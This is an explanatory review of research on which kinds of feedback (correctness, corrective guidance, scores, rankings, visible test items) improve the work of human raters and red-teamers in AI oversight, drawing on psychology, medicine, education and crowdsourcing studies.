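# Which kinds of feedback improve human raters and red-teamers in AI oversight

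## What feedback do raters and red-teamers get, and what would count as improvement?

AI developers rely on people to check what their systems produce. Raters label, score or compare outputs, while red-teamers try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failure. Developers use both groups' judgements to train AI systems and to decide how risky a system is, so errors in the judgements can end up in the product.

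Feedback here means the information that raters and red-teamers receive about their own work, whereas "human feedback" in AI research usually means the judgements that people supply to a model. Psychologists have studied the effects of feedback on people's work for about a century. Some feedback helps, but some leads people to give up or to raise their score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. Very few trials have randomly assigned feedback to people who oversee AI, so much of the evidence comes from other jobs and from laboratory tasks.

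### The work

Developers use much of raters' work in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the best of two or more answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters often indicate how strongly they prefer one answer over another. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale without ties. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

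Other raters flag hateful or dangerous outputs, and still others check facts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person saw single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot, researched them online and rated them as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They also marked their confidence on a four-point scale. In the first round, 475 people took part, working at about 25 sentences an hour, and their individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time.

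Red-teaming began as military scenario testing and reached AI through computer security. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users among those who do it. Some look for security flaws, while others write prompts meant to make a model produce racist, sexist or otherwise harmful material, and then have to read the output. Repeated exposure to such material has psychologically harmed content moderators and crowd workers, which is one reason to care whether feedback helps red-teamers continue the work or exhausts them.

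Red-teaming work varies widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. In some, one person only writes prompts, while in others different people prompt, judge and report. Organisers may pay a fixed fee, offer prize money or appeal to participants' wish to make AI safer.

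### Kinds of feedback

Kluger and DeNisi's *Feedback Interventions* defines a feedback intervention as "providing people with some information regarding their task performance". "Intervention" means that someone else supplies the information on purpose, so the term doesn't cover what a rater learns when she rereads an answer and spots her own mistake.

The definition does not limit the content of the message. Suppose a rater approves a fluent, well-organised answer that cites a nonexistent journal article to support its main claim. The organiser could reply in several ways.

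| Kind of feedback | What the organiser might write |
|---|---|
| Correctness feedback, verdict only | "Your rating of this answer was wrong." |
| Correctness feedback with the right answer | "Your rating was wrong. The right label is 'inaccurate'." |
| Corrective guidance | "The article in the second paragraph does not exist. Search for the title of every source before you approve an answer." |
| Score | "You got 41 of this week's 50 check items right." |
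| Progress feedback | "You got 41 right this week, up from 36 last week." |
| Comparative feedback | "You rank 30th of 80 raters." |
| Calibration feedback | "You were 'completely confident' about this answer and 19 others. You were right about 14 of the 20." |

Only the corrective guidance mentions the citation. After a bare "wrong", the rater has to guess whether the problem was the tone, the length, or a fact somewhere in the middle. A score or a rank covers many answers at once, so she may never find out which one she misjudged. Guidance takes more work, though, because somebody has to read the answer and find the fault, whereas a program can send out thousands of scores.

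Correctness feedback also requires the organiser to know the right answer. Organisers usually mix known-answer items, also called gold questions, into the ordinary work. These are task items whose correct answers the organiser already has. An item is "visible" if the rater sees the result. An organiser can also keep the result private and use it to decide whom to drop, in which case the item measures the rater but she learns nothing from it.

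Raters seem to get feedback inconsistently, and there is little public information about it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviews 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. It lists feedback to annotators among the recommended quality tools, alongside control questions and measures of agreement. But the reviewed papers rarely mentioned training annotators, and it notes that few studies have thoroughly investigated how any of these tools affects quality.

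The examples that surfaced vary widely. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises managers to send workers written feedback on their mistakes so that later labels improve. *Intentonomy* (2020), which presents a dataset of images labelled by the motive behind them, reports that workers periodically received messages telling them how many check items they had failed. One worker replied that the emails were reassuring, but that doesn't show whether the labels improved. Neither case involves judging AI outputs. In the DeepMind study, raters took an entry quiz with immediate feedback and had to get every question right before they could start. Jain and colleagues describe no further feedback after the quiz.

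Feedback takes longer to reach raters who produce commercial preference data. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers ratings in weekly batches over six weeks, with the early weeks set aside for calibrating what the developer wants. A rater on such a contract who passed the false citation would probably learn of the mistake through the vendor days later, if at all.

Red-teamers see the system's reply immediately, and it often shows whether the attack worked. This is not an intervention by Kluger and DeNisi's definition, since nobody supplies it on purpose, but it is far more feedback than the fact-checker gets. Little is public about what other feedback red-teamers receive, and Zhang and colleagues say that non-disclosure agreements often hide red-teaming practices from outsiders. In the review by Feffer and colleagues, evaluation ranges from the evaluator flagging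 a success afterwards to a numeric score fed back into the attack loop. But 190 of the 228 cases describe automated attackers, so this range is a poor guide to what human red-teamers are told.

### What would count as getting better

The most direct measure of a rater's improvement is accuracy on known-answer items, though it is only as good as the answers. Jain and colleagues took theirs from a separate pool of raters with special training in fact-checking. Three of these raters judged each sentence, and the majority view became the reference label. The researchers discarded any sentence that one of the three thought needed no assessment. This is sensible, but it means that "accuracy" here is agreement with better-trained people on sentences that all three considered checkable. A rater could improve on such items and still do poorly on the less clear-cut material that makes up the rest of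 her work.

The mix of items matters too. If every planted answer contains a false citation, a rater who rejects everything scores 100%.

Agreement with other raters is easier to measure because it needs no reference answers, and some comparisons between two flawed answers may have no right answer. But people can agree on a mistake. Klie and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity, and note that consistent labels are necessary but not sufficient to show that a dataset captures what it should. If nine of ten raters pass a fluent answer and the tenth looks up the citation and rejects it, the tenth scores worst on agreement. Something similar happened in the first DeepMind round, where the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched the reference label 80.6% of the time. Voting beat the average individual, but the majority was still wrong on roughly one sentence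 in five, and anyone who disagreed with it on those sentences was right.

Calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches how often she is right. When she says she is 80% sure, she should be right about 80% of the time. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, is a common way to grade such forecasts. A rater who passed the false citation while "not at all confident" has done less damage than one who was "completely confident", since someone can send her doubtful cases to a second reader. Both mistakes count the same towards accuracy. Scoring raters on accuracy can even work against calibration. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as an incorrect answer, which did no harm in their study because nobody saw the running total. But if an organiser showed raters a score computed that way, a rater in doubt would do better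 to guess.

Improvement is harder to measure in red-teamers than in raters. Possible measures are the number, severity and variety of the failures they find. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that asking a chatbot for "three peer-reviewed sources" makes it invent citations, then rewords the request forty times and reports forty failures that all show the same problem. A colleague spends the same week on a single route to dangerous medical advice and reports one failure. The first red-teamer scores higher on number and the second on severity, but neither has found much variety.

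Fact-checkers can be scored on the share of planted errors they catch, but red-teamers can't be scored this way because nobody knows how many ways a chatbot can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no failures does not show that the risks are low. It adds that the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change which risks an exercise covers. If red-teamers find more failures after new feedback, the rise might therefore come from the feedback, from a reworded brief or from a weaker system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming.

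### Performance and learning

All of these measures can rise while raters are getting feedback and fall back when it ends. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "performance" for what can be observed during or just after training, and "learning" for the relatively permanent change that shows up later or on related tasks. If a rater gets a message after every missed citation and starts looking citations up that week, her performance has improved. If she is still looking them up a month after the messages stop, she has learned something. If she has also begun to check quotations and statistics, which nobody warned her about, the learning has transferred.

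More frequent feedback can improve performance during practice but worsen it later, when the feedback stops. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment in which people learned to make an arm movement with two reversals of direction in a set time. One group saw its timing error after every attempt. Two others saw a graph of their errors only after each set of 5 or 15 attempts. During practice, the every-attempt group was the most accurate. Two days later, when no one got feedback, the 15-attempt group made the smallest errors and the every-attempt group made the largest.

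In another experiment Schmidt and Bjork report, one group got feedback on only half its attempts, frequently at first and then less and less. This group performed about as well during practice as people who got feedback every time, and remembered the movement better afterwards. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that constant feedback can become part of the task, so that removing it disrupts the skill, or that it keeps learners from noticing their own errors.

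It is uncertain how far this carries over to rating. Most of the evidence concerns movements, though Schmidt and Bjork also cite a study of people learning the programming language LISP in which less frequent feedback hurt practice but helped retention. People can feel their own arm movements, but a rater who passes a false citation gets no such signal, so reducing her feedback may leave her with nothing to learn from. The lesson about measurement is more likely to apply to rating. Scores collected while people are receiving feedback can mislead, and so can the learners' own opinions. In a study of keyboard training, people learned least from the practice schedules they liked best.

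Improvement that comes with experience can also be mistaken for an effect of feedback. When Jain and colleagues reran their fact-checking task with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. They attributed the gain to the raters' experience with this task and with other teams' factuality tasks. If a manager had introduced weekly scores between the two rounds, the scores would have appeared to cause the gain.

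### Reading the size of an effect

That rise is 7.6 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 10%. It is also a cut in errors of about 30%, since the error rate fell from 24.9% to 17.3%. All three figures are correct, but some make the improvement sound much larger than others.

Results can't be compared in points when one study measures accuracy and another measures typing speed, so researchers use the effect size d. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, found an average d of 0.41 in favour of feedback, but more than a third of the effects were negative.

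If feedback improved raters' accuracy by d = 0.41, a randomly chosen rater with feedback would outscore a randomly chosen rater without it about 61% of the time, assuming scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a similar spread. For example, if raters without feedback averaged 75% accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 points, raters with feedback would average 79.1%. The difference between two raters, one drawn from each group, would average 4.1 points with a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1 points. That average is 4.1 / 14.1 = 0.29 standard deviations above zero, so the rater with feedback would score higher in about 61% of pairs. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, explains how to get the same result by dividing d by √2 and looking up the answer in a normal table.

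So a randomly chosen person who gets feedback outperforms a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time. If feedback had no effect, the figure would be 50%. A d of 0.2 gives 56%, and a d of 0.5 gives 64%. For comparison, a random American man is taller than a random American woman about 92% of the time, which is a d of 2.

The 61% compares two different people, so it does not mean that feedback improves 61% of those who receive it. The number of points a given d represents depends on how much accuracy varies among raters. A d of 0.41 is about 4 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, but about 2 points if it is 5.

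## What have trials of feedback in other work found, and why does it sometimes do harm?

The experiments behind the average effect of 0.41 had very different results, and they show that well-meant feedback can make people worse at their work. Like everything else in this section, they come from classrooms, laboratories, offices and clinics rather than from AI oversight.

### How often feedback does harm

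For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that feedback helps. Kluger and DeNisi trace this belief mainly to Edward Thorndike and Robert Ammons. Thorndike argued in 1913 that news of success works like a reward and news of failure like a punishment, so both should improve performance. Ammons reviewed fifty years of studies in 1956 and concluded that feedback increases learning and motivation.

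There was evidence from the start that feedback can do harm. Thorndike himself noticed that school grades can impede learning. Ammons cited a report on a mechanical device that let students see at once whether their answers to a multiple-choice exam were correct. The device improved learning in most cases but made it worse in others, such as Russian vocabulary, and Ammons left out the cases where it did harm. He also treated people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance, which doesn't follow.

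Kluger and DeNisi tested the belief with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. For *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, they reviewed roughly 3,000 papers and technical reports and kept 131. Each study had to compare people who got feedback and no other treatment with people who got no feedback. It also had to measure performance rather than people's opinions of their performance, include at least ten participants, and report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. These studies yielded 607 effects, based on 23,663 observations of more than 12,000 people.

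Since only the feedback differed between the groups, it is the most likely cause of any difference in performance. But managers usually combine feedback with training, reminders or a talk about what to do next, and a meta-analysis this strict can't show how well those combinations work.

More than a third of the 607 effects were negative. That doesn't prove harm, because many of the experiments were small, and in a small experiment the feedback group can do worse by chance even if feedback helps. We still need to check whether chance could explain so many negative effects.

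After dropping some of the effects, Kluger and DeNisi found a mean effect of 0.38 with a variance of 0.45. They estimated that sampling error, the luck of who ends up in which group, would produce a variance of only 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3 (the square root of the variance). If feedback really had an effect of 0.38 everywhere, sampling error would push only about 10% of the results below zero.

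So most of the variation must have another source. Subtracting the two variances gives an estimate of how much the true effect differs from one setting to another:

0.45 − 0.09 = 0.36, which is a standard deviation of √0.36 = 0.6.

Zero is 0.38 / 0.6 = 0.63 standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal curve, about 26% of values are lower than that, so the true effect of feedback would be harmful in roughly a quarter of settings. The observed share is higher, at a third, partly because sampling error makes some small positive effects look negative. About 16% of settings would have a very large true effect, above 0.98.

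The quarter is a rough figure, because the true effects may not follow a normal curve and some of the leftover variance probably reflects differences in how the studies measured performance. It is also a share of settings, not people. A true effect of zero in a setting could mean that feedback affects no one there, or that it helps half the staff and hurts the other half.

### Why it can do harm

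Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, feedback intervention theory, starts from the idea that people compare feedback with a goal or standard and act on the gap. A rater who learns that she got 41 of 50 check items right has a gap to close if she was aiming for 45, but none if she was aiming for 40.

She can't attend to every gap at once, though, and only the gaps she attends to affect what she does. She may also be behind on her hourly quota, or worried about whether the project will renew her contract. A feedback message changes which of these she is thinking about, so two messages with the same facts can have different effects, depending on where they direct her attention.

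The theory arranges the things a person can attend to in a hierarchy. The bottom level is the details of the task, such as which sources to open and how to recognise a false citation. The middle level is motivation, or how much effort to put into the task as a whole. The top level is the self, which includes a person's opinion of her own ability and her worries about what others think of it. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that feedback would help less the further it drew attention from the task towards the self.

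If the rater approves an answer with an invented source and is told "Your rating of this answer was wrong," she will probably try harder at first. That is enough if she already knew how to check a citation and had skipped it to save time. But if she has no idea what she missed, extra effort won't help, and her attention will shift. She may focus on the details of the task and experiment with new ways of checking, or she may focus on herself and spend the next ten answers wondering whether she is any good at this.

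Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons why the second path hurts performance. Thinking about herself takes up mental capacity she needs for the task, and it can set off emotions that interfere with the work. The damage should be greatest on complex tasks, which need all the capacity she has. On simple tasks, attention to the self may even help, just as an audience helps people do easy things and hinders them with hard ones.

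One small study they cite, a 1996 master's thesis by Kairi, suggests that both effects can occur within a single task. Participants saw three lights, had to work out which was farthest from the other two, and then moved a finger from a waiting key to the target. With an experimenter sitting beside them, they moved faster but took slightly longer to start. The slowdown was not statistically significant, so it's only a hint. If it is real, a rater who feels watched might click faster but take longer to decide, and a single measure of her output could miss both changes.

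Kluger and DeNisi found no difference, on average, between the effects of feedback about success and feedback about failure. They suggest that two reactions are at work. The further a result is from the standard, in either direction, the more aroused people become and the more they think about the task. But the better the result, the more pleasant they feel and the more their thoughts wander to other things. Which reaction matters more may depend on the job. For example, pleasant feelings might help with creative work, while high arousal might hinder it.

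### Which features went with larger effects

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi recorded features of each feedback message, task and setting, called moderators, and compared the average effect of feedback with and without each one. Threat to self-esteem and task complexity vary by degree, so for these the table compares the quarter of effects where the feature was strongest with the quarter where it was weakest.

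| Feature | Mean d with the feature (or top quarter) | Mean d without it (or bottom quarter) |
|---|---|---|
| Message gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Message reports progress since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Recipient has a set goal (marginally significant) | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Message contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Message is discouraging | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
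| Task complexity (marginally significant) | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Most of these findings fit the theory. Correct solutions and goals direct attention to the task, while praise and discouragement direct it to the person. A d of −0.14 for discouraging feedback means that a randomly chosen person who got it would outperform a randomly chosen person who got no feedback about 46% of the time. For progress feedback, with a d of 0.55, the figure is about 65%.

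The average effect of praise on performance was still slightly above zero. Praise here means a comment about the person, such as "You're one of our most talented raters", rather than good news about the work, such as "You got 48 of 50 right".

Whether a message compared the recipient with others made no statistically significant difference, although the theory predicts that comparative feedback should do badly because being ranked leads people to think about themselves. Goal setting and task complexity were only marginally significant, even though the gap between complex and simple tasks is the largest in the table. A gap that large can still be unreliable if the effects within each group vary widely.

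Kluger and DeNisi nevertheless advise organisations to give feedback only together with goals, because feedback about an agreed goal keeps attention on the task. They add that employees who want more feedback than they get often lack clear goals. A rater who keeps asking how she's doing may therefore need better guidelines more than a weekly score.

### Feedback to doctors

The largest body of more recent trials comes from medicine. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often a health professional follows recommended practice, for instance in prescribing antibiotics, and reports the result back to them. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* pools 292 randomised trials found up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials, which most often concerned prescribing and ordering tests.

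In the 177 trials that compared feedback with a control group on yes-or-no measures, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points. The mean, weighted toward larger trials, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If a doctor followed a guideline with 60 of every 100 patients before the feedback, the median gain would raise that to about 63 and the mean gain to about 66. The mean is higher partly because a minority of trials had much larger gains. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so feedback made no difference or did harm in about a quarter of the trials.

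Most of the Cochrane trials combined feedback with something else, usually education for the clinicians (56% of study arms), and trials with more of these additions tended to find larger gains. Kluger and DeNisi excluded such combinations. The Cochrane figures are therefore closer to what an organisation would gain by introducing feedback in the usual way, but they may overstate the effect of feedback alone. Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

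The estimated benefit has also shrunk as trials have accumulated. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* reports a median gain of 7 points in the first Cochrane review, in 2003. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* gives a median of 4.3 for a later edition with 140 trials, and the median is now 2.7. Perhaps newer trials address habits that are harder to change, or perhaps doctors in the control groups already perform better than before.

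Cochrane also looked at which features went with larger gains, adjusting for how well the professionals did at the start and how many other measures accompanied the feedback. Gains were larger when the data described the individual rather than the team, and when the feedback involved a local colleague whom the recipient already knew. They were also larger with interactive formats than with purely written feedback or lectures, and when recipients had help using the feedback and a plan for what to change. This agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's view that feedback works best when it leads people back to the task, since an action plan deals with the task's details.

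Professionals with the most room for improvement gained most. Kluger and DeNisi remarked that the people who most need feedback benefit least from it, but they were thinking of people struggling with hard or unfamiliar tasks. A doctor who orders too many blood tests can usually order fewer without difficulty. She may not have realised that she was ordering too many, and she can learn that from a number.

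### Benchmarks and repetition

Two of the Cochrane results are harder to reconcile with the older work, and the first concerns comparison with other people. Gains were larger when feedback compared recipients with top performers or a benchmark, but comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. In head-to-head trials, which randomly assign people to one version of feedback or another, feedback with peer comparison worked better than feedback with no comparison. This is stronger evidence than a pattern across separate studies, and it counts against any general rule that comparison is harmful.

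The theory may be able to explain the result, because a benchmark can work as a goal. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for 45% of her patients with coughs, and learns that the best clinics do so for 20%, has a clear standard for a decision she will make again tomorrow. If she learned only that the average was 44%, she could conclude that her rate was fine. But this explanation comes after the fact, and nobody designed the trials to find out what the doctors were paying attention to.

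It also suggests that benchmarks help less when people don't know how to reach them. The doctor knows how, but a rater may not. If she learns that the best raters catch 95% of false citations while she catches 70%, she knows she has a problem but not what they do differently. Her rank, say 30th of 80, is even less useful, since it doesn't show how many citations anyone caught. Ranks can also tempt people to cheat or give up.

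The other surprise is that repeated feedback went with smaller effects in the current edition, which has 292 trials, after going with larger effects in the edition with 140. The reviewers describe the newer result as "contrary to expectations". Organisers may repeat feedback mainly when a habit is hard to change, which would explain both the repetition and the smaller effects, so the result doesn't show that doctors should get feedback only once. People may also stop reading a report that arrives every month, or come to rely on it, like the people in Schmidt and Bjork's experiment who did best while they got feedback on every arm movement and worst once it ended.

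The data don't show which of these explanations is right, but the reversal does show that moderator results are weak evidence. The same organisation asked the same question twice, with more trials the second time, and got opposite answers. Kluger and DeNisi's table rests on the same kind of comparison, and they tested their theory on the same studies whose contradictions it was meant to explain.

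### Later reviews of schools and workplaces

Education has produced the most research on what a feedback message should contain. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.48 after they removed extreme values, and 17% of the effects were negative. The new average is a sizeable correction to Hattie's earlier estimate of 0.79, which was an average of other people's meta-analyses and counted some studies more than once.

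Wisniewski and colleagues obtained Kluger and DeNisi's original data and included the education studies from it, so their meta-analysis overlaps with the 1996 one and isn't an independent confirmation of its result. Half of the effects in the newer meta-analysis come from studies published by 1985.

They found larger average effects for feedback that gave more information. Plain rewards and punishments averaged 0.24. Corrective feedback, which they define as telling learners whether an answer was right and what the correct answer was, averaged 0.46. "High-information" feedback, which had to include all of this and also help learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they worked, averaged 0.99.

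An effect of 0.99 is very large. A randomly chosen student with such feedback would outscore a randomly chosen student without it about 76% of the time. But there are reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice. The figure is based on 42 effects, and the researchers sorted studies into the three types by reading their abstracts, which often leave out exactly what the students were told. About a quarter of all the effects in the meta-analysis come from studies that measured the same people before and after feedback, without a control group. Those effects averaged 0.63, against 0.42 in controlled studies, probably because they include improvement that practice would have brought anyway.

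Wisniewski and colleagues also found signs that unfavourable results go unpublished. Effects averaged 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations. The journal effects had the lopsided distribution that appears when small studies with disappointing results are missing, but the dissertation effects did not. Some of the extreme values the team removed were barely credible. For example, an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning had extracted four effects from one experiment, the largest of them 11.98. The experiment had only two treatment groups and two control groups and reported no standard deviations, so Wisniewski and colleagues couldn't work out where the four numbers came from.

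A separate meta-analysis of learning with computers and other technology, by Cai and colleagues (2023), gives some support to the ordering of the types. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a research summary for German teachers, reports its results as values of g, a measure similar to d that corrects for small samples. Telling learners only whether they were right had an effect of 0.23, giving the correct answer 0.36, and giving an explanation 0.69. Feedback on how learners plan and monitor their own thinking had an effect of 0.52, smaller than that of explanations. Each figure is based on between 7 and 14 studies.

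*A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 116 trials of feedback that students received through digital systems and found an average effect of 0.41. It reports that any simple feedback, including being told only whether an answer was right, was more effective on average than none. The effect varied with the subject, the type of assessment and how much control learners had.

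In schools, feedback helps on average, and more informative feedback helps more. Its effect on motivation is weaker. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.33 on outcomes such as persistence and interest in the work, but 21% of the effects were negative. Rewards or punishments that carried little information accounted for 86% of the negative effects. Motivation matters in rating work because organisers need people to keep paying attention for weeks, not just to pass a test.

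Workplace research is in a worse state. *A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024) concluded that 25 years of studies had not produced a consistent body of knowledge, partly because researchers define feedback loosely and start from different assumptions. *Performance feedback: A critical systematic review*, by Emma Heine, Robert Liden and Jeroen Stouten, appeared shortly afterward and covers 173 studies.

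According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Performance feedback* (2025), Heine, Liden and Stouten conclude that positive feedback consistently improves performance, while negative feedback works only under particular conditions or when the employee and supervisor have a good relationship. This conflicts with Kluger and DeNisi, who found no average difference between positive and negative feedback, and found that praise was associated with weaker effects.

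Some of the conflict may come from what each review counted. In an office, negative feedback usually comes from a boss who also decides on pay and promotion, whereas in many laboratory experiments it is a number from a stranger. Feedback from a boss is more likely to make people think about themselves. Heine, Liden and Stouten also complain that few studies specify whether the feedback was positive or negative, which makes their own conclusion about the difference less certain. On the available evidence, a manager would be unwise to replace error reports with compliments, because a rater who passes a false citation needs to find out about the mistake.

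### How far this applies to AI oversight

The safest lesson for AI oversight is that feedback can do harm. Negative effects have appeared in laboratories, schools and clinics, and sampling error can't explain them all. There is no obvious reason why rating AI outputs would be an exception.

It is much less certain which features would help raters. Nobody randomly assigned studies to use praise or to set simple tasks, so the features in the table tend to occur together. A discouraging message, for example, is usually also a threat to self-esteem and is counted under both headings. Progress feedback requires people to repeat the same kind of task, so part of its 0.55 may be due to the repetitive, easily scored tasks that researchers tend to choose. A rater's score could also change for reasons unrelated to progress if her items switch from medical advice one week to computer code the next.

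Process feedback, which is about how someone carried out a task rather than how it turned out, seems the most useful kind but has the least evidence behind it. For a rater who keeps missing false citations, it would mean telling her what was wrong with the way she checked them. Kluger and DeNisi had only six effects for this kind of feedback. The school results on explanations give it some support, but a teacher explaining fractions knows the method, while an organiser may know that a rating is wrong without knowing how the rater arrived at it.

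Task complexity is the most worrying moderator. On the most complex quarter of tasks, feedback had almost no effect on average (0.03). If the true effects on these tasks vary as much as they do in the whole set, with a standard deviation of 0.6, then about 48% of them are negative. Much oversight work seems to be this complex. A rater comparing two long answers has to weigh accuracy, relevance and safety at the same time, and a red-teamer has to invent an attack as well as carry it out. Kluger and DeNisi also mention an earlier review that found feedback harmed learning in judgement tasks, which make up most of raters' work.

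However, task complexity was only marginally significant, and "complex" is a crude label. Kluger and DeNisi illustrate it with the difference between remembering 5 cues and remembering 15, and say they have no theory of what separates one type of task from another. Oversight also includes simple tasks, so the same weekly score might help a rater who spots racial slurs but distract one who checks legal arguments. An average effect near zero on complex tasks also doesn't mean that every kind of feedback fails on them. Explanations might work where scores don't, but the 1996 data contain too few examples to tell.

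An advantage of the medical trials is that they tested feedback on busy professionals in their real jobs. Their finding about room for improvement may carry over to raters. The raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study made more errors in the first round than in the second, so there was more room for feedback to help in the first. But most of the medical trials tried to change prescribing and test-ordering, decisions that doctors already know how to make, and they could measure success from patients' records. The feedback also tended to work better when it involved a respected colleague whom the recipient knew. A crowd worker who gets an automated message about an item she rated days earlier has no such colleague and may not remember the item.

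## Does telling people which test items they got wrong improve their judgement?

Feedback on known-answer items takes little effort to give, because a program can mark them within seconds. The evidence on whether this feedback improves people's judgement comes from crowd workers who drew boxes around faces or sorted shopping results, and from people who searched images for rare targets, not from people judging AI answers.

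### How test items work

A known-answer item looks like ordinary work until the rater submits her answer. If the item is visible, she then sees whether she was right before the next item, usually with the right answer beside her own. If it is hidden, she moves on without knowing it was a test.

Hidden test items can improve a dataset without improving anyone's judgement, because the organiser can drop raters who get too many wrong, or give less weight to their votes. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, mention a film-rating task in which weighting workers by their error rates on items with known answers raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%.

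A rater who has seen the answer to a visible item can remember it next time, so the organiser needs a steady supply of new ones. Workers may also learn to spot the test items. Both types of test item cost money. If one item in five is a test, a fifth of the work the organiser pays for produces no new labels.

### An experiment with faces

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) compared visible test items with other ways of improving crowd work. The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs had between 1 and 14 faces each. To score a box, the researchers divided the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. Scores ranged from zero for a missed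 face to 100% for a perfect box.

Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. A rater checking a long AI answer may have a similar problem, since she doesn't know how many false claims it contains until she has checked the whole answer.

The researchers tried five remedies. Two paid workers more for photographs with more faces, through either a price set in advance or a bonus afterwards. Two others changed the workflow. One split each photograph into jobs of up to three faces, and the other passed the whole photograph from worker to worker, with each adding up to three boxes.

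The fifth remedy was visible test items, one for every four ordinary photographs. After submitting a test photograph, workers saw how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face and how accurate each box was. They also saw the correct boxes next to their own.

| Condition | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No remedy (baseline) | 73.7% |
| Price set by number of faces | 69.1% |
| Bonus afterwards | 59.5% |
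| Split jobs, other workers located the faces first | 71.7% |
| Split jobs, researchers located the faces from the answer key | 67.5% |
| Photographs passed from worker to worker | 55.6% |
| Visible test items | 75.5% |

Only the test items improved accuracy over the baseline. The other remedies lowered it, except for the split jobs in which workers located the faces, where the difference was not statistically significant. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that the bonus failed because workers were unwilling to do extra work for money that wasn't guaranteed.

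The 1.8-point gain from test items is small and less certain than the significance test suggests. Workers could do as many photographs as they liked, and all of the baseline's answers came from just 24 people. The researchers compared submissions rather than people, so a few unusually careful or careless workers could have moved a condition's average.

Adding consequences improved accuracy more. In the final version, a banner showed each worker a running accuracy score and a quality tier, and high scorers earned bonuses. Anyone who failed a test item immediately got another one, and the program blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. Accuracy rose to 79.3%, 5.6 points above the baseline (a 7.5% relative increase).

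The simple version of the feedback accounts for 1.8 of those 5.6 points, or about a third. It came with a warning that workers who fell below the standard would lose access to future tasks, although the researchers did not block anyone at that stage. When they replaced the warning with a bonus, accuracy was 74.7%, which was not significantly different. Every group that got feedback also faced a possible penalty or bonus, so the experiment can't show what feedback does alone. The remaining 3.8 points came from the full package, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the running score, bonuses, repeat tests and blocking.

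Blocking makes the result especially hard to interpret, since removing the worst workers raises the average even if nobody learns anything. Many workers in the test-item conditions also left after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues took this as a good sign because it suggested that quality checks were driving some workers away. That may well be good for the dataset, but part of the gain could then come from who stayed. The researchers measured accuracy only while the test items were running, so the workers may not have kept drawing better boxes once the feedback stopped.

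### Testing before the work or during it

Hettiachchi and colleagues also varied when the test items appeared. One group got them all at the start, and another got them at regular intervals. For a third group, the gaps between tests widened over the first fifty photographs, and after that only one photograph in twenty was a test.

Average accuracy was 75.5% in the first two groups and 75.7% in the third. The paper concludes that the combined schedule is significantly better than either of the others, but it reports no test comparing them directly. Each average has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

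A better argument for the combined schedule is how accuracy changed as the work went on. Accuracy declined among workers who were tested only at the start, as it did in the baseline, but held steady under the regular and combined schedules, which both had test items throughout. The combined schedule used 11 test items per 100 photographs, compared with 20 for the regular one.

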